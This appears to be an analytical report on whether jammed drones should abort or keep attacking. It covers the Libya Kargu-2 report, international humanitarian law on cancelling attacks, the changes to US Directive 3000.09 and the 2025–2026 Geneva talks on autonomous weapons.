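A weapon that homes on jammers also attacks without supervision. Scharre calls the Harpy an autonomous weapon because the person who launches it doesn't know which radar it will strike. By contrast, a pilot who fires a missile at a particular aircraft has chosen the target, even if the missile later switches to home-on-jam. A jamming signal is better evidence of a military target than a vague shape in a camera image, since few civilians operate powerful jammers. But it doesn't show who owns the jammer or who is standing next to it, and a homing drone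 could easily find one of its own side's jammers. The Mini Harpy, a smaller model that its manufacturer unveiled in 2019, adds a camera so that an operator can watch the target and abort the dive, but the operator can't do either if the jammer cuts the link to the drone.

### Where a person can stay in control

On a fairly stable front, where pilots can work within a few tens of kilometres of their targets and have time to prepare, fibre-optic cables largely remove the incentive to build drones that keep attacking when jammed. Most drones fly in such conditions. Ukrinform's *«Мадяр»: 95% дронів використовують на полі бою* (2026) reports Robert Brovdi, the Ukrainian drone commander known as "Madyar", as saying that 95% of drones are used on the battlefield and the rest for long-range strikes. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Hezbollah is adopting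 fibre-optic drones too.

Even at short range, though, cables haven't stopped the development of autonomy, because each drone on a cable needs a pilot and pilots are scarce. Russia has used both methods on the same aircraft, the Molniya. In November 2026, four months after Russia began using the pilotless version in large numbers, Beskrestnov reported a sharp increase in fibre-optic Molniyas with a range of up to 30 km, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Russia had tried the cable a year earlier without adopting it widely, so the autonomous version evidently didn't make human pilots redundant. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, still expects the balance to shift towards autonomy, and has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing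 the course of the Ukraine war*.

The longest cables now in use are about 50 km, far too short for deep strikes such as Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries. Satellite links reach that far, but they can fail in a steep dive. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer, suggests another way to keep a person involved. A jammed reconnaissance drone would keep searching its assigned areas, then fly back towards its operator until the link returned and it could report what it had found. People would still decide whether to attack, but a mobile launcher might have left by then.

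One person can't fly a swarm of dozens of drones by cable. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small Ukrainian swarms whose drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. A better link would let a supervisor stop the drones, but it wouldn't give that person time to judge each attack.

At sea, distances are long, ships move, and there are few places to put a relay, but cables work over shorter distances. For decades, operators aboard submarines have steered heavy torpedoes through a wire that unwinds behind the torpedo. If the wire breaks, a torpedo such as the American Mark 48 can continue the attack using its own sonar.

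## What can go wrong when a jammed weapon keeps attacking?

Torpedoes and sea mines have had fail-safe rules for more than a century. A 1907 Hague convention bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. It also bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them. States wanted to protect peaceful shipping from weapons that nobody could stop.

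Supporters of fail-safe defaults for drones have a similar worry, that once the link has failed, nobody can act on anything they learn afterwards. The earlier model reduced this danger to two numbers, a 0.1 chance of a wrong strike and a loss W if one happened. Both depend heavily on what the weapon does after it loses contact, and for how long.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people who use autonomous weapons don't choose, and probably won't know, exactly what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, describes control as both a mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Jamming prevents the physical act, however good the commander's judgment is.

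Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe a scale of five levels of human control proposed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level four, a program selects and attacks targets, but a human supervisor can abort the attack. At level five, the program acts without a supervisor. Jamming the supervisor's link can move a weapon from level four to level five in mid-flight, unless the weapon defaults to ending the attack.

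These critics are mainly concerned with weapons that select their own targets. The ICRC expressly leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or locking on to targets chosen beforehand. Its objections therefore apply more strongly to a jammed drone that searches for a target than to one that finishes a dive its pilot began.

### Surrender, ceasefires and civilians

A soldier can become a protected person within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements may look much the same to a sensor. Even governments disagree about some signals. The United States and Canada interpret a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium interpret it as surrender.

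Jamming cuts off a pilot who might have recognised a surrender and turned the drone away. How much protection is lost depends partly on how long the pilot would have had to act. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* questions whether people can reliably monitor a weapon until impact and abort it when necessary, and a pilot may not notice much in the last eleven seconds of a lock-on attack. A supervisor has far more time to intervene during a half-hour search, so losing the link matters more in that case.

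Better cameras and software might eventually recognise most surrenders, but they can't detect a ceasefire, because a tank looks the same just after one begins as it did just before. If the two sides have agreed a starting time in advance, the crew can program the drone to stop attacking by then. If they announce the ceasefire while the drone is in the air, the crew can stop it only over a working link. One strike after the ceasefire begins might restart the fighting, which would make W far larger than the value of any tank.

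Civilians may also arrive after the link fails. The drone's camera might show a bus stopping beside a missile launcher, but somebody still has to judge whether the likely civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the launcher. That advantage depends on the wider battle. If the army has just cancelled the air raid that the launcher threatened, destroying it may no longer be worth much, and a drone without a link cannot receive that news.

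A decision to attack goes out of date faster for some targets than for others. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objects by nature. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. Suppose an operator selects such a lorry, the link fails, and the drone finds it again twenty minutes later. By then the soldiers may have got out and the owner may be driving home. A tank selected at the same time would still be a military object, although the drone's own side may have captured it.

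### Mistaken targets

Loitering munitions used to search mainly for radars, which are relatively easy to identify by their transmissions. The drone-warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that no child carries a powerful radar in a backpack, but that image-recognition software might mistake a child for a soldier. He pointed to a study in which changing a single pixel was enough to change how software identified an image. The Verge's article appears in Rešlová's law-of-war case study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Bode and Watts, writing for the ICRC (2023), note that armies now use loitering munitions against many kinds of object and against people, including in populated areas.

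In the Ukrainian tests described earlier, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots had spotted. Missing a target wastes a drone but doesn't endanger bystanders. The dangerous mistake is classifying something harmless as a target, which can happen often even when the software is good.

Suppose a jammed drone searches an area with 5 military lorries and 200 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises 90% of the military lorries and wrongly classifies 2% of the civilian vehicles as military. On average it will flag 4.5 military lorries and 4 civilian vehicles. If it attacks the first vehicle it flags, that vehicle has a 47% chance of being civilian. These numbers are invented, but whenever civilians greatly outnumber targets, a small error rate produces a large share of wrong strikes. The earlier model's 0.1 chance of a wrong strike would be too low here.

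Decoys add to the problem. If the defender puts out ten dummy lorries and the software accepts 90% of them as targets, the drone will flag another nine objects, and only about a quarter of everything it flags will be a real military lorry. The dummies may draw some attacks away from civilian vehicles, but they also waste drones, which is why decoys made continuing to attack less attractive in the earlier calculation.

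Defenders can also try to fool the software. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe how printed patterns on or near a tank can make image-recognition software overlook it or classify it as a civilian vehicle. They also warn against trusting manufacturers. The maker of Russia's KUB loitering munition advertises AI that identifies targets, but the technical documentation suggests a much simpler system that follows contrast in an image. A commander who believed the advertising might let a jammed drone keep attacking when it could barely tell one vehicle from another.

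Software that is accurate in general can still make mistakes in a particular place. In an example from the ICRC, a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have converted for military use may also attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Participants in consultations held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that herders in some regions carry guns to protect their livestock (*Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS*, 2025). Software trained elsewhere might classify them as fighters.

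Defenders of autonomy reply that people make terrible mistakes too. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, reported in 2013 the argument that autonomous weapons should be compared with human conduct, "which is not always a very high standard". This argument has some force for autonomous weapons in general. It is weaker for weapons that keep attacking when jammed, because the alternative is then often no attack at all rather than an attack by a fallible pilot. It is somewhat stronger if the army would otherwise shell the whole area, because more civilians might then die if the drone is sent home than if it continues.

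### One mistake repeated by a swarm

A human pilot who misidentifies a bus usually attacks one bus, but fifty drones running the same software may all make the same mistake. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warn that a single failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets.

Suppose each of fifty drones has a 2% chance of attacking a civilian object. If their errors are independent, the swarm will average one wrong strike per mission, and fewer than one mission in a thousand will have more than five. Now suppose the errors all come from one shared flaw, such as a type of roof that the software confuses with a launcher. The average is still one wrong strike per mission, but 98% of missions have none and 2% have fifty. Testers who flew twenty missions would have a 67% chance of never seeing the flaw.

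With a working link, a supervisor could limit the damage. If the drones struck one minute apart and the supervisor needed just over two minutes to notice the error and stop them, they would make three wrong strikes instead of fifty. But a strong enough jammer would remove this protection from the whole swarm at once. The enemy would also choose when to jam, perhaps just as the drones reached a street full of civilian traffic.

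The ICRC also objects that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody designed or can reliably predict, and a commander who can't predict a weapon's effects can't limit them as the law requires. It adds that swarms that attack people might break the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. If the software can't recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, a second wave of drones may kill the people who survived the first.

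If drones return home by default when jammed, a single jammer can turn back a swarm of fifty. The incentive to let drones keep attacking may therefore be greatest in swarms, where the possible harm is also greatest.

### What happened in Libya?

The best-known report of drones attacking without a link to an operator comes from the Libyan civil war. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya (2021)*, prepared for the UN Security Council, said that ordinary armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 then hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The Panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity"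 between operator and munition.

The Panel's account doesn't establish that a robot hunted people on its own, though news outlets around the world took it as the first such case. It describes how the weapons were programmed, not what they did in any particular attack, and the word "or" leaves open which type of drone struck the convoys. The Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control, and Kallenborn pointed out that one flying autonomously looks exactly like one with a pilot.

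The Panel also did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the Panel did not specify whether there were deaths. A later paragraph of the Panel's report mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean Haftar's forces. In the original text, which Rešlová reproduces, the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and the Panel credits their defeat to a combination of autonomous weapons and ordinary armed drones. Long-range artillery also took part in the offensive, so it would be hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

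The evidence for autonomy was also limited. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* reports that war and the pandemic kept the Panel from working freely in Libya, so it relied mainly on testimony and social media. The article argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the Panel could hardly have known that they were flying without a pilot. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, though STM had an obvious interest in doing so. STM's own advertising had described onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people.

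The episode also provides little evidence about jamming. The Panel describes a Turkish system that jammed the drones of Haftar's forces, who were the Kargu-2's targets, but it doesn't describe anyone jamming the Kargu-2. Its report is good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya and that investigators believed they could attack without a link, but it doesn't confirm that a jammed drone kept attacking or that an autonomous weapon killed someone.

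### The duty to cancel an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC describes this as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack, and considers it part of customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

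Applying this to a jammed drone raises two problems. The first is who has to notice that the attack should be cancelled. An operator might learn from a second drone that a school bus has stopped beside the target, when the jammed drone hasn't detected it. The second is what counts as "feasible". The operator can't cancel the attack once the jamming starts, but before launch the army could have set the drone to break off if jammed, or used another weapon.

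The ICRC emphasizes these earlier choices. It argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when the weapon is activated, and that commanders must make sure every possible strike will be lawful, allowing for any change in circumstances they can reasonably foresee. Using such a weapon doesn't excuse them from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a fibre-optic drone could reach the same target and let its pilot call off the strike, the law might therefore require the army to use it.

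The ICRC also wants users to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. It says a weapon that doesn't allow this should destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that shuts it down once it no longer serves its military purpose. This is close to a fail-safe default, but it doesn't settle how soon the weapon must shut down. A drone that searched for ten minutes after losing its link and then disabled itself might still serve its purpose during those ten minutes. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations similarly suggested "fail-safe features" to ensure that armies can meet the duty to cancel an attack.

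Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, takes a more permissive view, arguing that the law requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. He thinks machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He accepts that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack, but says the evidence for cancelling may come from outside the weapon or from its own sensors. On this view, a jammed drone could comply if its software reliably broke off the attack when a bus appeared. The ICRC replies that such technical features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

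Many governments seem to fall between these positions. SIPRI (2023), a research institute in Stockholm, found that states seem to agree that people may rely on autonomous functions to help them apply the law, but also widely agree that this reliance has limits. Other lawyers look at each use separately. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, reject an outright ban and argue that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful only if people misused them.

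Article 57 probably doesn't require every drone to turn back the moment its link fails. If a pilot has locked on to a tank in an empty field, there may be no reason to cancel the attack. The case for a legal duty is much stronger when an army expects jamming and sends a drone to search for targets in an area with civilians, because the army can foresee the loss of control and choose another default before launch. UNIDIR's participants listed the risk of jamming among the things planners should investigate before an attack.

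### Shells and missiles can't be recalled either

Supporters of a fail-operational default can reasonably reply that armies have always used weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Jensen quotes Horowitz and Scharre, who trace this back to the catapult and call "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch" the essence of a projectile weapon. Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel the launch of a missile or the firing of a field gun. If using such weapons is lawful, it seems odd to demand more of a drone.

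The reply does show that the law can't require every weapon to be recallable in flight. How far it justifies letting a jammed drone keep attacking depends on how long the drone flies after the last human decision, how large an area it can strike, and who chose the target.

Suppose a missile has 30 seconds left to fly towards a vehicle that a pilot chose, while a jammed loitering munition has 30 minutes left to search and will attack any vehicle its software classifies as military. In this example, the missile endangers people within 50 metres of its target, and the munition flies at 100 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide. Suppose also that at any given spot there is a 1% chance each minute of a change that would make a strike there unlawful, such as civilians arriving.

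| | Missile | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last human decision, at the end of the flight | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Who chooses the target | The pilot | The software, from a type of vehicle |
| Area in which people may be in danger | 0.008 km² | 25 km² |
| Distance a car at 50 km/h can cover in that time | About 420 metres | 25 km |
| Chance that a given spot has become unlawful to strike | 0.5% | 26% |

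The munition's area is about 3,000 times as large as the missile's. The pilot's side needs to know about traffic within a few hundred metres of one vehicle before firing the missile, while the munition's crew would have to consider every car that could drive into a 50 km strip within half an hour, which is more than any commander can check. The onboard camera may detect some of the changes, but it has to do so for every vehicle it might attack.

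Horowitz and Scharre say that meaningful human control requires, among other things, that operators make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. They argue that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets these requirements, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers. The crew of the jammed munition also makes a conscious decision, but with much less information about what the weapon will strike.

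A jammed munition that keeps attacking is a problem because it combines a long flight with a large search area and a target that nobody has picked. A cruise missile may also fly for half an hour, but towards one building that people chose and studied beforehand. An anti-vehicle mine can stay active for years without anyone choosing its victim, but it doesn't move, so an army can fence off the minefield and warn civilians. The jammed munition's 50 km search strip is too large to fence off.

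A drone that has locked on to a tank 300 metres away is much more like a shell or missile, because its pilot chose the tank and the drone will reach it in about eleven seconds. Unlike with an ordinary shell, however, the drone's designers could have given it a way to break off in flight and decided not to. Breaking off may also be more dangerous than continuing if it brings an armed drone down on the houses next to the tank.

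Armies can make the loitering munition more like a missile by limiting its search. If it had only three minutes to search after losing its link, it could cover 2.5 km² instead of 25, and the chance that a given spot had become unlawful to strike would fall from 26% to about 3%. But the software would still choose the target, and in a crowded area it could pick the wrong vehicle in the first minute.

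## What do military rules and treaty talks require when the link is lost?

Neither US policy nor the draft rules under discussion in Geneva set a default for armed drones that lose their link. Both let an army choose whether a jammed drone flies home, lands, or finishes an attack that its pilot began. They are stricter about a drone that starts looking for its own target. The 2012 US policy covered that case in one sentence, which the Pentagon removed in 2023.

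### The sentence that the Pentagon removed

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, was the first detailed policy on autonomous weapons that any country published, according to Human Rights Watch. It is an internal instruction, not a law, and doesn't bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only what an operator has selected, can go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also give approval before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

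Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could go through the ordinary process only if it was designed not to select and engage new targets by itself when communications were "degraded or lost". It could then attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Other defaults remained open, so a drone could return home, circle, or keep diving at the tank its pilot had chosen.

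The excluded behaviour was not completely forbidden, because another paragraph let the senior officials approve weapons that didn't meet the condition.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier directive and dropped its sentence about lost communications. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The new text doesn't explain the deletion, and Human Rights Watch's comparison of the two versions doesn't discuss it. The drafters may have thought the sentence was redundant, because a mode that searches for new targets when jammed is an autonomous mode and needs senior approval anyway.

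But the two tests can give different results. The old condition concerned what a weapon would do after losing its link, whether or not anyone wanted it to, while the new exemption depends on what the weapon's makers and users intend.

### Jammed drones under both texts

Both versions allow a drone to finish an attack on a target it has already locked. For example, a pilot might mark a tank before the enemy jams the link, leaving the software to steer the drone into it. Both texts list terminal guidance towards a selected target as a semi-autonomous function, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to select. Here the pilot chose the tank before the jamming began, so the drone can go through the ordinary process, and neither text requires it to turn back.

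If the designers instead program the drone to search for another target once the enemy jams it, it needs senior approval under both versions. In 2012 it would have failed the condition on lost communications. The 2023 text expressly covers weapons that have both kinds of mode, so the drone needs approval because it has an autonomous mode, even if it would use that mode only when jammed.

The deleted sentence matters more when the software makes a mistake. A jammed drone might lose its target tank in smoke and lock on to a similar vehicle nearby. Nobody intended the drone to choose a target, so it may still qualify as semi-autonomous under the 2023 text.

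| What the drone does after losing its link | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes its attack on the tank the pilot marked | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Searches for a new target, as its designers intended | Senior approval | Senior approval |
| Locks on to a different vehicle by mistake | Breaks the specific rule on lost communications | Falls under a general duty to reduce such mistakes to acceptable levels |

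The 2023 text is the stricter of the two about what an operator can select. Both versions allow a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the 2012 text didn't define the phrase. An army could have argued that every tank of a certain model in a district was such a group, and that a jammed drone hunting for them was only attacking what its operator had selected. Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

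Both texts treat certain homing weapons as semi-autonomous even if they lock on only after launch, provided the crew uses tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected targets. A jammed drone that flies to where its pilot last saw a lorry, then locks on to whatever lorry it finds there, might qualify as semi-autonomous.

That argument weakens quickly if the lorry is moving. If the seeker covers a circle 500 metres across, a lorry driving at 50 km/h from the centre can leave it in 18 seconds. After that, the only lorry in view may belong to someone else. Neither text sets a time limit for such cases, so the answer depends on how likely the drone is to find the right vehicle under the crew's procedures.

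The directive may not cover the simplest drones. Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided missiles. An FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand until impact, by radio or fibre-optic cable, could fall under that exclusion if it counts as a munition. Adding lock-on would bring it under the directive, because the operator would no longer be guiding it manually at the end.

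These rules give American designers an administrative reason to prefer lock-on to free search. Lock-on lets a drone complete many of the attacks that jamming would otherwise stop, and it goes through the ordinary process. A search mode might allow some more, but the weapon would then have to pass senior review twice.

### When does a weapon have to stop?

Both versions contain a rule that looks like a fail-safe default. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that couldn't complete its engagement in the time its commander and operator intended had to end it or "seek" more operator input before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other conditions, and replaces "seek" with "obtain". A jammed drone can seek input but can't obtain it, so it has to end the engagement if it can't stay within its limits.

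This rule doesn't require a drone to stop just because it loses its link. If a crew gives a drone ten minutes and an area two kilometres square, and jamming begins after three minutes, the drone can carry on for another seven unless its target drives out of the area. But a commander who wants drones to continue through jamming can set wider limits. A drone given half an hour and 25 km², like the loitering munition in the earlier comparison, could search until its battery ran out without breaking the rule.

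The rule also doesn't guarantee how any particular drone will behave. Under the 2012 text, testing, training and procedures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons stayed within their limits. The 2023 text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is weaker, as Human Rights Watch argues, but no test programme can cover every way an enemy might jam a drone, so testers could not have met the old standard. The new wording doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

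The current directive comes closer to a fail-safe default for autonomous weapons that have a human supervisor. Some of these weapons can skip senior review if they defend against sudden or massed attacks, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In 2012 this exemption covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms, where the supervisor could sit close to the weapon. The 2023 text extends it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the supervisor may be far from the weapon and connected to it by radio.

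A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if it is designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. The directive lists jamming among the possible causes of failure. If a gun on an uncrewed boat kept firing after its link failed, it would have trouble meeting this definition unless the supervisor had another way to stop it. A gun that stopped firing would fit much better, but an enemy could then jam the boat and attack it safely. This is the same sanctuary problem, here for a defensive weapon. Designers can avoid it by giving up the exemption and applying for senior review.

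### "Never engaging targets"

Both versions require designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and both define failure broadly enough to include jamming, spoofing and decoys. A strict reader could conclude that a drone should always return home when jammed, since it can't hit the wrong thing if it doesn't attack.

Under a definition added in 2023, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

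Human Rights Watch lists this among the problems with the new text. It responds that never engaging targets may be exactly right for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or targets people. A jammed drone that searches for soldiers would meet both conditions.

The Pentagon's wording is reasonable in allowing some risk, because a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. However, the directive doesn't define "acceptable", and the risk depends partly on what the enemy does. A drone might strike the wrong thing on 10% of the flights where it loses its link and on no others. If the enemy jams one flight in twenty, the average risk is 0.5% per flight. If the enemy jams every flight, it is 10%. An official who assumed light jamming could approve the drone in good faith, and the enemy could then raise the risk twentyfold by jamming every flight.

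The directive partly guards against this. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures, so an honest assessment of this drone should use a figure closer to 10%.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the Pentagon removed several references to "control". The 2012 text referred to losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". An official told campaigners that the change was for technical accuracy. The new wording is arguably better for jamming, because a jammer interferes with a drone's operation but usually doesn't take control of it.

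### How strong is the senior review?

A drone that searches when jammed needs senior approval, but little is public about how officials use this power. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, and in January 2023 an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch and other groups whether any had undergone it since.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". An army losing most of its drones to jamming would have a good case for claiming that need, so the waiver is most likely to be available in the same conditions that create the incentive to let drones search.

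A 2023 addition, however, requires a new review of an already approved autonomous weapon if changes in the countermeasures it is likely to face take it outside the earlier approval. If officials approved a weapon for use against insurgents who had no jammers, its developers might have to submit it for another review before the armed forces used it against a country with thousands of jammers. The same applies to substantial changes in the weapon's software or intended targets.

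The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a rewrite within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new directive had been reported by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego raised objections, and a Senate committee drafted its own provisions.

The wording of the new version could decide how the United States treats jammed drones. If the rewrite abolished senior review for weapons with an autonomous mode, a drone that searches for targets when jammed would face no more scrutiny than one that completes a dive its pilot started. If it removed the definition of a specific target group, an operator could again claim to have selected a whole class of vehicles. Restoring the 2012 sentence would mainly help with drones that pick the wrong vehicle, because testers would have a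 specific behaviour to look for.

### The Geneva drafts

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of government experts has spent the past three years drafting "elements" of a possible agreement.

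The experts' draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommended that states ensure autonomous weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner" and/or contain a mechanism that makes them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

The "and/or" makes a large difference when a drone is jammed. A state could meet the recommendation with only a radio-controlled off switch, which the operator couldn't use once the enemy started jamming. A self-deactivation mechanism would work without a link, and fitting both would give more protection.

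The Geneva draft also doesn't specify when a drone should deactivate itself, so a drone could do so as soon as its link failed, after an hour, or when its battery was nearly empty. The 1907 Hague convention is more precise about free-floating mines, which must become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them. An hour is longer than most small drones can fly, but the same kind of rule with a shorter deadline would set a lost-link default.

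Other recommendations would limit the damage a drone can do after losing its link. States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A drone that lost its target because of jamming and widened its search area on its own would presumably violate this last recommendation.

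All of these are things that states "should" do. The draft uses stronger language for a few prohibitions, including one on using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. That prohibition could apply to a jammed drone. Using a drone to search a busy town would seem to be unlawful from the start if the commander expects the enemy to jam the link and can limit the drone's effects only by watching the video and calling off bad attacks. Using the same drone over an empty training ground, or for a very short search, might be lawful.

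The draft changed again before the experts finished. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July version with four detailed measures on human judgement and control, down from five in December. The July version no longer included a restriction, supported by the ICRC, that would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The December item containing that restriction had also confined the weapons to a defined perimeter.

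On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their final report by consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

This definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it would cover a drone with a search mode even while its link works and a pilot is flying it. It would also cover the Azov corps's drones if their software can choose targets, whatever the unit's policy. A drone that can only finish an attack on a target its pilot has marked probably falls outside the definition, because a person selects the target. If so, the measures on deactivation and time limits would not apply to it.

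In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari raises a further difficulty. He points out that the experts no longer require a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated" and now refer only to components "operating together". In a network, a sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and a third machine may attack it. The components that make up the weapon can change from one moment to the next.

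Jamming is one way that change could happen. If the recognition software runs on a computer at the base, cutting the link stops the drone from selecting targets. If it runs on the drone, the drone can still select targets after the link is cut, but its operators can no longer intervene. Two drones in the same kind of network could have opposite legal positions once the enemy starts jamming.

### How governments read the rules

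Even governments that accepted the final report interpret it differently. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus but stated its own reading of paragraph 36(d), part of the passage on human judgement and control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey considers that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

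Navigation is uncontroversial, because a jammed drone has to find its way home. Self-protection could include shooting. Turkey's wording also leaves open whether the functions a person authorises in advance can include an attack. If they can, a drone that keeps searching inside its authorised area after losing its link would comply.

China has proposed a much narrower category of weapons to ban. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of these weapons: no way to terminate the weapon once it has started, lethality, no human control at any point in the task, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and evolve beyond what people expect. In 2022 China used similar features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described acceptable ones as always under human control and said people must be able to suspend them at any time.

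A jammed drone that keeps attacking fits neither description well. Its makers can say it isn't a weapon that nobody can terminate, because it has a stop command and only the enemy's jamming prevents the operator from using it. But it also isn't a weapon that people can suspend at any time, because jamming blocks the command. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, very few real weapons would qualify, and a drone with an ordinary stop command almost certainly wouldn't.

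The United Kingdom's published policy is looser than the American directive. Its 2022 statement on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. Jamming prevents real-time supervision but does not remove limits that were already set. Under this policy, a British drone that lost its link could therefore continue its attack or turn back, depending on what its commanders considered appropriate.

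The ICRC wants more than any of these governments has accepted. In its August paper, it asked the experts to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restore the limit that allowed such weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. Under those rules, a jammed drone could search for tanks, warships or military radars, but not for soldiers or for civilian lorries that an army had borrowed.

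These additions would remove many of the worst cases, but they would not settle what a drone does by default when it loses its link. It could still search for half an hour afterward. The ICRC's separate demand for timely deactivation applies more directly to jamming.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November would use the experts' work to start formal negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) acknowledged that the final report didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made, but called it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. The ICRC had said much the same about the July draft.

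The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the member states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

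Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign criticised it as a diluted mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. That majority couldn't override the objections because of the consensus rule.

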